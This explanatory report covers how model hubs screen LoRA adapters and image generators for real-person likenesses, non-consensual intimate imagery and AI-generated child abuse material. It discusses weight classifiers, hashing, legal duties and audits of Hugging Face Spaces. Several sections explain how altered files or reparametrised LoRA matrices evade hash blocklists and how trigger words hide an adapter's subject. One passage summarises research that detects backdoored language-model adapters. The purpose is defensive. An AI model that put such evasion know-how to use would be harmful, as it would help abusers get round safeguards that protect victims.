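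The hub can enforce a rule on likenesses with clothed portraits alone, so it never has to make an intimate image of a real person. To test a suspected undressing adapter, it can use a picture of an invented adult, as AI Forensics did in its test of Spaces. It can't test for child sexual abuse material this way, because making the test image would be a crime in many countries.

In *Learning on LoRAs*, Putterman, Lim and colleagues (2024) measured how well adapters followed prompts by generating pictures from 33 fixed prompts. This took 660 passes through the image model for each adapter. A hub that ran the same test on 900 uploads a day would generate about 30,000 pictures daily. Civitai's users published around 109,000 pictures a day in 2024, so the extra load looks manageable for a company that already runs a generator.

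*Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) argues that testing outputs doesn't scale to a hub, because someone has to keep devising prompts and reviewing the results as uploads grow. This is a good argument against searching for every possible harm, but a weaker one against a narrow likeness test, where the prompts stay the same and software scores the results.

Tests most often miss an adapter's subject because it appears only in response to a word the tester doesn't know. In *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute looked for signs of this in 13,224 adapters with detailed training records. About 12% used a rare trigger word, which is often just a convenient way to call up a character. Only 22 adapters had both a rare trigger word and training meant to preserve the model's ordinary behaviour when the word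 is absent. Deliberate hiding may therefore be uncommon, although a maker who wanted to hide something could also delete the training record.

### Matching files that the hub has removed

Once a hub has removed an adapter, it needs to stop people uploading it again. The simplest method is to keep a hash of the file, a short code computed from all its bytes. Identical files have the same hash, and checking a new upload against the stored hashes takes almost no computation.

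Civitai introduced a check for exact copies in October 2026. It refuses a file that is already live on another creator's page and unpublishes copies found during scanning. It also withholds a bounty award if the winning file is already on someone else's model. These rules seem designed to protect creators from theft, but the same check could also block files that the hub has banned. To block those files across sites, hubs would have to share their lists. 404 Media reported that after Civitai's 2025 ban, some users used software to copy its models to Hugging Face in batches. A shared list would have caught the unaltered copies.

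Altered copies are the problem, because a change to a single byte gives a different hash. Someone can edit the notes stored in the file or save the weights at a different precision without any visible effect on the pictures. LoRA adapters have a further weakness that comes from their mathematics. A model uses only the product of the two thin matrices, BA, and many pairs of matrices have the same product. For any r × r matrix G that has an inverse,

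(BG)(G⁻¹A) = B(GG⁻¹)A = BA

A rank-1 adapter shows how this works. If B is the column (3, 1) and A is the row (2, 4), their product has the rows (6, 12) and (2, 4). Setting G = 2 doubles B to (6, 2) and halves A to (1, 2), which changes every number in the file but leaves the product the same. Any nonzero number would work for G here, and at rank 16 any invertible 16 × 16 matrix would. The same adapter can therefore be stored as countless files that have different hashes but behave the same apart from tiny rounding errors.

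The remedy is to compare the products. One standard measure of how alike two adapters are, for a given matrix in the base model, is

similarity = ⟨B₁A₁, B₂A₂⟩ / (‖B₁A₁‖ ‖B₂A₂‖)

The numerator multiplies the two products entry by entry and sums the results, and the denominator adjusts for their sizes. Two stored forms of the same adapter score 1, even if someone has changed its overall strength, and unrelated adapters should score far lower. The hub doesn't have to build the large matrices, because the numerator equals the sum of the diagonal entries of (B₁ᵀB₂)(A₂A₁ᵀ). For two rank-16 adapters, both bracketed matrices are only 16 × 16. A threshold a little below 1 would allow for small edits.

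This won't catch a maker who retrains an adapter on the same 20 photographs, since the new adapter will differ from the banned one. The hub can instead run both adapters on the same prompts and check whether the same face appears. To do this, it would have to keep a copy of the banned adapter, or at least a template of the face.

### Reading the weights

Comparing adapters' matrix products finds those that the hub has seen before. To recognise new ones, researchers train classifiers on adapters whose content they know. The classifiers then predict what an unfamiliar adapter was trained on, without needing the uploader's description or a generated image.

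Putterman and colleagues showed that such a classifier should not just read the numbers in the file, because an ordinary neural network treats two stored forms of the same adapter as unrelated inputs. Their alternative, GL-net, shrinks B and A with matrices it learns in training and then multiplies the results, so that G and its inverse cancel. They proved that GL-net gives the same answer for every stored form of an adapter.

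The researchers tested GL-net on 3,900 adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.4, each made from 21 pictures of one celebrity. GL-net predicted five attributes of the person, such as facial hair, from the weights alone with 91.3% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the ordinary network. Processing each adapter took a few seconds at most, even for adapters sized for the largest language models. But the researchers had made all the adapters themselves, at one rank and for one base model, and predicting that a man has a beard does not identify him.

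#### Tests on adapters from Civitai

Suriyakumar and colleagues worked with real uploads. Their method, Gaussian probing, loads the adapter into its base model and feeds in random noise without a prompt. It records the model's internal activity during the denoising steps, without producing a picture, then averages that activity over many noise patterns and gives the result to a simple classifier.

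Probing was compared with a classifier that read compressed raw weights, using roughly a thousand Civitai adapters for SDXL, about half of them trained on adult material. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a random adult adapter scores higher than a random safe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The two methods did about equally well at first, with 0.924 for probing and 0.920 for raw weights.

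The raw-weight classifier relied on a shortcut, the size of an adapter's changes to the model. People who make adult adapters tend to choose higher ranks and learning rates, which suggests larger changes, and a classifier given only the size of the change in each layer did about as well. When the researchers rescaled every layer's update to the same size, the raw-weight score fell to 0.832, while the probing score rose slightly to 0.943. A hub would have missed this weakness if it had tested its classifier only on ordinary uploads. Even the better score is uncertain, because the adult and safe labels came from uploaders' information, user flags and an automatic rating of gallery pictures.

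The same study tried probing on adapters held by authorised organisations and known to specialise in child sexual abuse imagery. Probing flagged all of them, but there were only 18 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 34 for SDXL and 74 for Flux. With no misses in 18, the true miss rate could still be about 15%. For Flux, the classifier also wrongly flagged 4.2% of the safe adapters.

Probing doesn't require generating images, but it can still take a lot of computation. The UK researchers repeated it with 1,024 noise patterns and 30 denoising steps, or 30,720 passes through the model for each adapter. That is more than 46 times as many passes as Putterman and colleagues needed for their 33 prompts. Suriyakumar and colleagues used only four noise patterns for some of their Flux tests, so a hub might need far fewer than 1,024.

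#### A cheaper method

*Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* describes a method that checks an adapter without running the model. For each matrix that the adapter changes, the method calculates the direction in which BA pushes the model's internal state most strongly, called the leading left singular vector. A classifier then takes the directions from many layers together as input. These directions depend on the product BA, so replacing B and A with BG and G⁻¹A doesn't change them, and neither does rescaling. An ordinary processor can do the calculation.

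The researchers couldn't lawfully train the adapters they wanted to detect, so they used harmless substitutes. On 957 adapters covering seven subjects, including faces, birds and textures, the classifier had an average AUROC of 0.976. When it had to choose a single subject for each adapter, its average accuracy across the subjects was 76%, so a high AUROC does not mean nearly every individual decision is right.

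A second classifier sorted face adapters into child, youth and adult, with an AUROC of 0.993. Adding random noise as large as the weights barely affected its performance. When the researchers hid the age behind a trigger word, the AUROC fell to 0.83. They also ran the classifier on 627 adapters that had nothing to do with age, and it classified none of them with high confidence. That is encouraging for a hub, where most uploads are unrelated to the harm in question. However, all these adapters came from the researchers' own computers and had one subject each, while people on hubs often mix several subjects in one adapter. The researchers also found two moderately effective ways to evade detection and withheld the details.

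#### Likenesses and language models

None of these studies built a detector for adapters of real people, but their results suggest that a classifier could learn to recognise an adapter trained on a single face. However, many users invent a woman, generate pictures of her and train an adapter on them so that she looks the same in every scene. A classifier could confuse her adapter with one of a real woman, and the weights don't show whether anyone gave consent. A weight classifier for likenesses would therefore work best for choosing which files to send to face matching or human review.

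A different concern with language-model adapters is hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a certain phrase. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, reduced each adapter to 20 numbers, five for each of four kinds of matrix. A simple classifier then separated poisoned from harmless test adapters with 100% accuracy on three small models. It learned from labelled examples of poisoned adapters, so it might miss a new kind of attack that leaves different traces.

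### How many flags would be right

Even when a check is accurate, most of the uploads it flags can be false alarms if what it looks for is rare. Suppose a hub receives 10,000 uploads, and its screening catches 95% of likeness adapters and wrongly flags 2% of everything else. These rates are invented for illustration, and no hub has published its own. The first column of results uses the share of likeness adapters on Civitai in January 2025, and the second assumes a ban has reduced that share to 1%.

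| | 15.27% are likeness adapters | 1% are likeness adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Likeness adapters uploaded | 1,527 | 100 |
| Caught | 1,451 | 95 |
| Missed | 76 | 5 |
| Other files wrongly held | 169 | 198 |
| Share of flags that are right | 90% | 32% |

In general, if p is the share of likeness adapters, s the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

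The screening works just as well in both columns, but the second has so few likeness adapters left that wrongly flagged files outnumber them two to one. If a hub automatically deleted every flagged file, one in ten deletions would be a mistake before the ban and two in three after it.

When likenesses are rare, reducing false alarms raises the proportion of correct flags far more than catching the last few likenesses does. If 1% of adapters were likenesses, perfect detection would raise that proportion only from 32% to 34%, while cutting false alarms from 2% to 0.5% would raise it to 66%. Adding a second check with the same error rates could raise it to 96%, while missing five more likeness adapters. These figures hold only if the two checks make unrelated mistakes, and both might well wrongly flag an adapter of an invented woman.

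The hub should therefore hold a flagged file until a person has reviewed it, without penalizing the account. The delay is a minor inconvenience for an honest uploader, whereas a hub can't recall an adapter once people have downloaded it. The work also looks manageable, since at 293 flags per 10,000 uploads, a hub the size of Civitai in 2024 would have about 26 files a day to review. Reviewers who see mostly false alarms may start approving files without checking them carefully, so the hub should mix in some known cases to test them. It also needs to examine a random sample of the files that passed, because the five missed adapters won't be flagged for review.

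Reviewers will also make mistakes, and an uploader can contest a decision only if the hub explains it. Until August 2026, Civitai told users only that they had broken the terms of service, even though the moderator had recorded a reason. It now gives them the reason. Since October, a removed model's page has linked its owner to an appeal form, and banned users can appeal too. However, Releasebot's copy of Civitai's changelog mentions both "free appeals" and appeal fees. If most flags are wrong, a hub should not charge people to correct them, or should at least refund those who win their appeals.

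### What hubs say they run

Civitai gives the fullest account of its own system in *From Regex to Real-Time* (2025). At the start of 2025, it relied heavily on text patterns covering 18,000 concepts and their variations. Its engineers spent days dealing with each new way around the patterns. In March it added models that interpret images and hired Moonbounce, an outside company whose software lets staff write a rule and test it on hundreds of images before it takes effect. Civitai says that when payment companies demanded new categories in April, it put them into use within hours.

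By November 2025 Civitai listed text scanning of model descriptions and usernames, image classification, detection of celebrities and other real people, and a partnership with Thorn on child sexual abuse material. It also had a game, Knights of New Order, in which users rate pictures for maturity, and it counted millions of ratings a month. This labour is very cheap, since under the rules of November 2026 a player in the lowest paid rank would have to cast 4,000 correct votes to earn a dollar's worth of Buzz. The game helps with maturity ratings, but players can't tell that a woman in a picture is real if they have never seen her before.

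The post gives no error rates, and the checks it lists don't include inspecting an adapter's weights or generating test outputs with it. The post is also partly an advertisement, since Civitai says in it that the payment company Stripe accepted Civitai because of the system. A progress report from Thorn is not an independent test either, because it presents Civitai's measures under the heading "Civitai reports".

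Outside researchers describe a more limited system. Suriyakumar and colleagues, some of whom work at Thorn, wrote in April 2026 that Civitai had to rely on notifications from users and others to discover harmful models. Both accounts could be true if the automatic detection works mainly on pictures and text, while an adapter with harmless samples stays up until someone reports it. Wagner and Cetinic found it unclear how far Hugging Face looks for deepfake models before anyone complains.

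Nobody outside the hubs seems to have measured how well their upload screening works. The 935 likeness models that Wang and colleagues found on eight hubs show that some get through, but there is no matching count of those the hubs stopped. A hub could test its screening by inviting researchers to train adapters of volunteers, some famous but most not, and upload them under honest and disguised names. If an adapter passed, the researchers would withdraw it before the public could download it. The results for the unknown volunteers would be the most useful, because every published method of recognising a person starts with a list of people to look for.

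## Adapters for child sexual abuse imagery

A hub can test its screening for likenesses with adapters trained on volunteers, but it has no lawful equivalent for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). In Britain and many other countries, making or possessing such an image is a crime even if it is AI-generated and no one else sees it. In a House of Lords debate published on Parallel Parliament, the government accepted that people who test models for safety could face prosecution for images they create while testing. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues argue in *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* that most AI safety research relies on assumptions that don't fit these legal limits.

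Finding CSAM also creates duties that an ordinary rule violation does not. In the United States, a provider that learns of apparent CSAM on its service must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) and keep the contents of the report for a year. British regulations from 2026 require certain platforms to register with and report to the National Crime Agency, according to Digital Watch's *National Crime Agency to receive CSEA reports*.

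A moderator who treats such a file like any other could destroy evidence by deleting it, or commit an offence by sending a sample picture to a colleague for a second opinion. The hub should cut off public access at once, keep the file and the account's records where only a few trained staff can open them, and make the report. Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025) asks companies to state in their reports whether material is AI-generated and to include any prompts and model information, because this helps police find children who are in danger now. The American duty to report concerns imagery, so it may not cover an adapter whose page has no illegal pictures, but a hub can report one voluntarily.

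### What the Internet Watch Foundation counted

The most detailed recent figures come from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity with legal permission to view and keep CSAM. *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that in 2025 the charity's analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as showing realistic child sexual abuse. The number of videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025. Of these videos, 65% were in Category A, the most severe class in British law, compared with 43% of the criminal videos that were not AI-generated. Girls appeared in 97% of the AI-generated images in which analysts recorded the child's sex.

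The rise in videos is a poor guide to the overall trend. The Home Office's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* gives a total of more than 15,000 images and videos across 2024 and 2025. Subtracting the 2025 figure leaves about 7,000 for 2024. If both years used the same definition, the total rose by no more than about 15%, and the number of still images fell.

These figures also depend on what the analysts could find and recognise. Sometimes they can tell that an image is synthetic only because they know the victim and know that the event never happened, so they could count a convincing fake of a child they don't know as a real photograph. The Internet Watch Foundation adds that much of the material is on private devices and encrypted networks that it can't see.

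The 8,029 items are pictures and videos, while the evidence on adapters and other fine-tuned models consists of individual discoveries. In December 2025 the analysts examined one dark-web forum and found 202 models on offer. Some reproduced the likenesses of identified abuse victims, and others those of child actors, influencers or young sports stars. Analysts have also found free LoRAs trained on the abuse images of a survivor they call Olivia, who is now in her twenties. The Home Office factsheet mentions a web page with links to models of 128 named victims. These discoveries do not show how many such files exist, or how many are also on public hubs.

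The Internet Watch Foundation finds the images on both the dark web and the ordinary web. People on dark-web forums exchange models and discuss how they work, while people on the ordinary web more often advertise images for sale. Some forums ban members who use cloud-based generators, because the companies running the generators could trace the activity. Controls on hosted generation will therefore mostly stop less careful people, such as those whose requests involving minors Bouchaud and Semenzin recorded. More careful offenders need files they can run at home, so the hub's downloads matter more to them than its generator does.

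### CSAM in the LAION-5B training set

Abuse images can also enter a base model's training data before anyone makes an adapter for it. LAION-5B was a public list of web addresses for almost six billion captioned pictures, and developers used parts of it to train early versions of Stable Diffusion. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that 3,226 entries appeared to point to CSAM. Outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. Thiel relied largely on software that compares files with known abuse images, and child-protection specialists checked the results, so the researchers didn't have to look at the pictures.

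LAION, the German non-profit behind the list, withdrew it that month. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version without 2,236 links that child-protection organisations had helped it identify, including the 1,008 confirmed ones. The cleaned version did not change models that developers had already trained. The company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face the same month, but other users reposted the model. *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025) reports that Stable Diffusion 1.5 was still the most popular base model among dark-web offenders in November 2024.

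The suspected entries were fewer than one in a million, so they probably explain only a small part of what the model could do. A model that has learned about children from innocent pictures and about sex from adult ones can combine the two, so Thorn warns that removing CSAM from training data isn't enough. A hub can't assume that an adapter is safe because its base model had clean training data.

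### The British offence and authorised testing

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "thing" made or adapted for creating CSAM or helping to create it. As in the ban on undressing tools, a "thing" includes information in electronic form, so an adapter file can itself qualify. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The ban on undressing tools has a maximum of three years and does not cover possession.

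The offence covers a model only if someone made or adapted it to produce CSAM, so the ability to produce such imagery isn't enough. The Home Office says the offence is aimed at people who optimise models for this purpose, not at AI developers in general. An adapter that depicts a child actor and has innocent sample pictures is harder to classify, since prosecutors would have to show what it was for. A hub can avoid the question by refusing photorealistic adapters of any child.

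The CSAM offence may not yet apply. The Act became law on 29 April 2026, and its ban on undressing tools took effect two months later, but the official text of 25 August still marked the CSAM offence as not in force, with no start date. Until it takes effect, police have to rely mainly on the existing law against the images.

Once the law is in force, hubs will have much the same exemption as for undressing tools. This lets a hub disable access to a file instead of deleting it, which preserves evidence. But a hub that keeps the adapter to compare with later uploads might have to prove that it did so to prevent or detect crime. Keeping only the file's hash is safer, because a hash can't generate anything.

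Since 29 June 2026, the Act has also allowed ministers to create a defence for authorised testers. The defence could cover testing whether someone made a model to produce prohibited material and whether the model can produce it. Ministers can attach conditions, charge fees and withdraw an authorisation. The prohibited material includes faked intimate images of adults, so the defence could also cover tests of undressing adapters. Testers cannot rely on it until ministers make regulations and authorise them. A government press release, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, suggests AI developers and child-protection charities as possible testers.

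A few authorised organisations could test adapters for many hubs, so fewer people would handle the material than if every hub did its own testing. But these organisations couldn't test every upload to a site the size of Civitai, so hubs would still need to choose which files to send. British permission also wouldn't protect an American hub from prosecution in the United States.

### The United States

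In early 2026, the Internet Watch Foundation reported that no federal law explicitly made CSAM generators a crime. Prosecutors can use ordinary CSAM laws when a generated image depicts a real child, and obscenity laws when the child is invented. A federal district court has held that the Constitution may protect purely private possession of AI-generated material, but not its production. The proposed STOP CSAM Act would widen the liability of companies that host or promote CSAM.

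An American hub that stores an adapter without illegal sample pictures therefore faces less legal risk from the file itself than a British hub would once the new offence applies. Section 230 doesn't block federal criminal prosecutions, so it wouldn't protect an American hub that committed a federal crime.

The ruling on private possession does not make it safe for a hub to test adapters, because testing means producing images. Rebecca Portnoff of Thorn lists unclear law on testing image and video models as one obstacle to assessing them (Portnoff (2025), in *Safety by Design for Generative AI*). The EU's new ban on systems that generate CSAM does not authorise testing either.

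### What companies promised

In April 2024 Thorn and All Tech Is Human, another non-profit, persuaded ten AI companies, including Civitai, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Stability AI, to adopt child-safety principles called Safety by Design. Invoke, which makes image-generation software, joined that July. Hugging Face helped write the founding paper, Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), but is not among the eleven signatories that Thorn (2025) lists. Civitai is therefore the only large public adapter hub in the group.

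The signatories promised to assess whether their own models can produce CSAM before hosting them. They promised only to host other people's models "in a way that minimizes the hosting of models that generate AIG-CSAM" (AI-generated CSAM). They also promised to remove models built to produce such material and services that alter images of children to make them appear nude.

Portnoff and Simpson report that by April 2025 Civitai still wasn't assessing new uploads for this ability and had no process for assessing the models it already hosted. Civitai said it had researched automatic testing with fixed prompts but lacked the hardware to do it at full scale. It expected to launch a trial version later that year, but the list of checks it published in November 2025 did not include such testing.

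Civitai did remove some models, as its running totals show:

| Civitai's count since April 2024 | By January 2025 | By April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models taken down because they could produce CSAM | 198 | 282 |
| Models removed because someone had optimised them for it | 183 | 258 |
| Attempts to upload such optimised models that Civitai blocked | Not given | 380 |
| Undressing services removed | 4 | 19 |

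Civitai supplied these numbers, and Thorn did not audit them. The 258 optimised models amount to about one for every 1,200 models published on the site in a year. That could mean such uploads are rare or that Civitai finds few of them. The number of blocked uploads is also hard to interpret, because Civitai has changed how it tracks them since an earlier update put the number at 400.

The commitments have made Civitai disclose more than other hubs do, including work it hasn't done, but they include no penalty for missing a promise. In December 2025 Thorn and the UK AI Security Institute published a more detailed protocol that also addresses hosting services (AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*). When a member of parliament asked whether the government would make the protocol mandatory, a minister pointed to the existing duty on services to find and remove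 CSAM, and to further legislation (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

### Checks that avoid making the material

Text is the safest evidence for a hub to examine. A hub can search it for coded terms and victims' names that hotlines know from their work. Captions and file names left in the adapter can also help, though the Internet Watch Foundation warns that makers can remove them. A suspicious name is a good reason to hold a file, but the absence of suspicious text is weak evidence that the file is harmless.

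Hubs should compare sample images with hashes of known CSAM and use a classifier to look for new material. An ordinary adult-content filter isn't enough, because Thorn finds that such filters may miss signs specific to child abuse. If a sample appears to be CSAM, the hub should report it and has no reason to test the adapter further. Most uploaders, however, will know not to post such a sample on a public hub.

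A hub can also test an adapter for sexual content and apparent age separately, never prompting for both at once. In one test, it would check whether the adapter produces sexual images of invented adults, and in the other, whether it makes clothed people in ordinary scenes look like children. An adapter that does both deserves closer review.

Screening adapters by generating images from harmless prompts carries a serious legal risk for the hub, because an adapter trained on abuse images might still produce one. The hub would have made that image even if it deleted it immediately. It should therefore start with methods that produce no images, such as Gaussian probing or a weight classifier, and should not generate images with any adapter they flag.

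Errors also add up when a hub requires two positive results. Civitai told Thorn that its own detectors for minors and sexual content were 75% to 80% accurate on images from its generator. Metaphysic, a film-effects company, reported about 95% for sexual content but had more trouble estimating age. Suppose that each test catches 80% of the adapters it should catch and that their mistakes are unrelated. The share that both tests catch is then

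0.80 × 0.80 = 64%

Raising the detection rate of the sexual-content test to 95% would increase the share caught to 76%. Even without that improvement, holding back every adapter flagged by either test would catch 96%, but the hub would also hold back almost every adapter for adult sexual content and many harmless ones of children. The hub would do better to set the age test to flag young-looking adults too, and have trained staff review the files flagged by both tests. Staff should confirm a suspicion before reporting anyone, since a false report could ruin an innocent person's life.

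Even two accurate tests can miss an adapter that only reproduces a child's face, because the sexual content can come from another file or the base model. This is another reason to refuse photorealistic adapters of children outright.

Lists of known files are the easiest check for hubs to share. Portnoff and Simpson describe Thorn's list of hashes of models that it has verified as optimised for CSAM. Invoke blocks any upload that matches the list, and checks older uploads whenever the list grows. It had found no matches in its hosted service by April 2025. Civitai said it uses a separate internal list to block new uploads and to search its existing collection every day.

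These lists miss altered copies. Comparing adapters' matrix products is more robust, but a hub can't safely keep banned adapters to compare against. A hotline with permission to hold the files could do part of the comparison. It could multiply each adapter's product, BA, by the same fixed set of random vectors, adjust the results for overall strength, and give hubs only a few dozen of the resulting numbers. Different stored forms of one adapter would give almost identical numbers, but no one could rebuild the adapter from them. Someone would first have to test how often unrelated adapters match by chance.

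## Controlling generation on the site itself

When someone uploads an adapter, a hub can only predict how other people will use it. The hub has better information when people run the adapter in the hub's own generator, because the prompt, any picture the user supplies and the finished result all pass through its computers. It can refuse the request at any stage before showing the user the result. Mistakenly refusing a request also does less harm than mistakenly removing an adapter, because the user can reword the request and nobody else loses the adapter.

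These controls don't affect people who download the files and run them on their own computers. But Bouchaud and Semenzin point out that people who make NCII typically use online services, which require no technical skill. Better checks on a hub would therefore close an easy route for many of them. Some would move elsewhere, such as to the undressing bots in Telegram groups.

### The checks in order

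The site checks the prompt first, because checking text takes almost no computing and an early refusal avoids generating the picture. A word list can block a celebrity's name next to a sexual term, but it will miss misspellings, descriptions that avoid the name, and languages the list doesn't cover. A language model can catch more of these cases, but the prompt alone may not show whether a request is abusive. For example, a request to put someone in a swimsuit is routine for a clothing shop but abusive if the picture shows a colleague.

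Image editors also receive a picture, which the hub can check before the model changes it. The hub can compare the picture with hashes of known CSAM, estimate the age of anyone in it and look for a face. It can't tell whether the person agreed to the edit, and often can't tell whether the person is real, because a good generated portrait looks like a photograph. The safest rule is to refuse any request to undress or sexualise a person in an uploaded picture. This would block some lawful requests, including those from people editing pictures of themselves or of characters they invented. A hub could make an exception for pictures from its own generator, if it keeps a record of them and the original requests passed the same checks.

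The hub also chooses which adapters the generator will load. This list can be much shorter than the hub's public collection, so staff can examine each file more closely than at upload. The generator can refuse combinations of adapters, such as one for nudity with one for a real person's face. This check fails when a maker disguises what an adapter depicts, and it does nothing when the base model can produce the image without an adapter.

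Next, a classifier examines the finished picture. Only this check can stop a result the prompt didn't ask for, such as a nude that appears because an adapter's training pictures were explicit. A nudity detector may be enough on a site that forbids all nudity, but a site that allows adult content also has to work out whether the person is real. If the user edited a photograph, the site can compare the face in the result with the face in the original. A picture made from text alone has no original, so the site has to check the face against a list of known people and will miss anyone who isn't on it.

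Even a perfect nudity detector would miss some abuse. Bouchaud and Faddoul (2026), in *Automated Detection of NCII Capability*, report that some users asked for clothed women in sexualised poses. The hub needs a broader classifier for sexual or degrading content, which will also make more mistakes with fashion and dance photographs.

The last control is action against the account, which matters because users can keep trying. Suppose the output classifier catches 80% of forbidden pictures, which is close to the accuracy Civitai reported for its own detectors in 2025. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one picture gets through in n attempts is

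1 − 0.8ⁿ

This is 20% for one attempt, 67% for five and 89% for ten. If the hub instead suspends the account at the third blocked picture, the average number that get through first is

3 × 0.2/0.8 = 0.75

If the classifier catches 95%, the average falls to about 0.16. In practice the errors won't be independent, because repeated attempts at the same picture look alike and the classifier may miss them all. But the calculation shows why a hub shouldn't allow unlimited attempts.

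A strict count would also punish heavy users who have done nothing wrong. If the classifier wrongly blocks one ordinary picture in 200, someone who makes 600 pictures will have three blocked on average. The hub should therefore count blocks over a short period and have a person review them before it suspends anyone. Suspension works better on a generator that requires an account and payment, as Civitai's does, than on one that anyone can use without logging in.

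These controls require the hub to examine what people type and upload, much of which is lawful and some of which is intimate. The hub can limit the intrusion by automating the checks, deleting requests that pass, and keeping blocked requests only as long as a review or the law requires.

### What AI Forensics found on Hugging Face

Few popular Spaces on Hugging Face have any of these checks, according to the study AI Forensics published in July 2026. On 25 June, Bouchaud and Semenzin took up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces in each of 14 generative tasks. They had a language model, GLM-5.2, read the source code of those that produced images or video and look for moderation. The review covered nearly 500 Spaces, according to a letter from the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026). Only 3%, or about 15, showed evidence of checking outputs, and none checked prompts or input pictures.

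The few Spaces that checked outputs mostly used the safety checker that comes with Stable Diffusion. When it flags a picture as sexually explicit, the Space shows the user an error message instead of the picture. The checker is free and public, so cost is unlikely to explain why the other developers left it out. Some may have wanted to allow adult content, and others may never have thought about it.

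The code review has two weaknesses. GLM-5.2 may have misread some programs, and a Space's code doesn't reveal filters that operate elsewhere. For example, a Space that sends each request to another company's server might rely on that company's moderation. Bouchaud and Semenzin partly addressed this by testing nine leading image-editing models. Seven of them undressed an AI-generated person on a plain request. Nine models is a small sample, but they were the ones a visitor was most likely to encounter.

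The researchers then measured what visitors wanted by putting their own image-editing Spaces on Hugging Face and recording the requests for a week. They answered every request with an error message instead of a picture. They didn't advertise the Spaces for sexual use, and they told visitors not to submit personal information or content they had no rights to. After removing duplicates, they had 1,081 requests in 33 languages, a mix that an English word list would have handled badly. They used a second model, Google's Gemma 4, to sort the requests so that they had fewer to read.

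The percentages in the study have different bases, so the approximate numbers are easier to compare:

| Requests | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | | 1,081 |
| Sexual requests | 73% of all requests | 789 |
| Requests to undress or otherwise sexualise the person shown | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| Requests of that kind aimed at women | 95% of the 655 | 622 |
| Sexual requests aimed at a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |

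About 61% of all requests were attempts to undress or sexualise somebody in a picture. Most of the rest were ordinary edits, such as removing a background.

A language model made these judgments too. The researchers checked a subset by hand but published no rate of agreement. Age is especially hard to judge from a picture, so the number of minors is less certain than the overall share of sexual requests. Bouchaud and Faddoul later wrote that children were the targets in "up to 4.5% of cases". If they meant 4.5% of all requests, that is about 49 requests instead of 53. They didn't explain the difference.

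The visitors also weren't typical of people who edit pictures. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) gives Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT as examples of mainstream tools that refuse such requests. People they refuse have to look elsewhere, but people who want to brighten a holiday photograph don't, so unmoderated editors probably attract a much higher share of sexual requests.

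Bouchaud and Semenzin call their 73% a lower bound because they hadn't presented their Spaces as sexual tools. That is reasonable compared with Spaces that advertise nudity, but the share on an ordinary editing Space could be higher or lower. The error messages may have pushed the figure up, since visitors who got no picture might have reworded their requests and tried again. The researchers recorded no accounts or network addresses, which protected visitors' privacy but means nobody knows how many people sent the 1,081 requests.

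The researchers acknowledge that some of the people in the pictures may not exist, so 655 is the number of attempts, not victims. But even if half the attempts involved invented people, more than 300 in one week would have targeted real people, on Spaces that had only just appeared and didn't work.

Bouchaud and Semenzin also found material on Hugging Face that a moderator could identify without any of this technology, often with an ordinary text search. A search for Spaces tagged as not safe for work returned undressing tools. Some users had posted comparisons of undressing services, with notes on price and scores for how well each one preserved the victim's face.

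### Whether Hugging Face could filter its Spaces

The main source for Hugging Face's response is the Joint Economic Committee letter, which relies on reporting by *WIRED*. The company reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in how some developers of image-editing tools used safeguards and said it was working on the problem. It also reportedly argued that there was no technical way to check the prompts and results of every Space on the site.

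That second statement reflects a real difficulty, because each Space is a program that someone else wrote. One may take a prompt from a text box, another from a menu, and a third may send the user's picture to an outside server. Hugging Face provides the computers, but the programs have no standard point where it could find the prompt and the finished picture. With 1.5 million Spaces, it couldn't adapt a filter to each one by hand.

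AI Forensics responded in August with a prototype that tests Spaces from outside. Such a test needs no access to real users' requests. It submits a picture of a person with a request to undress them, as a visitor could. Face-recognition software such as ArcFace then checks whether the face in the result matches the original, and a detector such as NudeNet checks for nudity. If the result is explicit and the face matches, the Space can make NCII from a photograph. If the result is explicit but the face has changed, it shows somebody else and may be harmless.

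A Space can be tested automatically only if a program can operate it. According to Bouchaud and Faddoul, 83% of the 55 most "trending" image-editing Spaces, or about 46, use Gradio, a framework that gives almost any such application a standard interface for other programs. Staff could test the remaining nine or so by hand. The researchers ran the system on Hugging Face and found multiple Spaces that could undress the person in a picture.

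Bouchaud and Faddoul published neither the number of Spaces nor any error rates, so their prototype shows that testing is possible but not how well it works. They concede that the threshold for a matching face is arbitrary. Their method also can't detect a Space that makes fake nudes of celebrities from a name alone, because there is no input face to compare. They suggest adding celebrity recognition, but consider the gap modest because 96% of the NCII requests they received involved people who weren't public figures.

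Even if Hugging Face is right about filtering every request, it could still test its most popular Spaces. It would then know which Spaces need safeguards, and their developers could add them. Most general-purpose editors would fail, so deleting every Space that failed would remove many tools people use for ordinary work. Hugging Face could instead give the developer a deadline to add an output check, suspend the Space if the developer doesn't, and repeat the test at irregular intervals in case the developer later removes the check.

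Hugging Face also has more influence over these programs than its answer suggests, because it has owned Gradio since 2021. It could build a face-and-nudity check into the framework and turn it on by default for image editors. Gradio is open source, so a developer could remove the check, but Hugging Face could refuse to run the altered version on its own computers.

### Questions from the Senate and referrals in France

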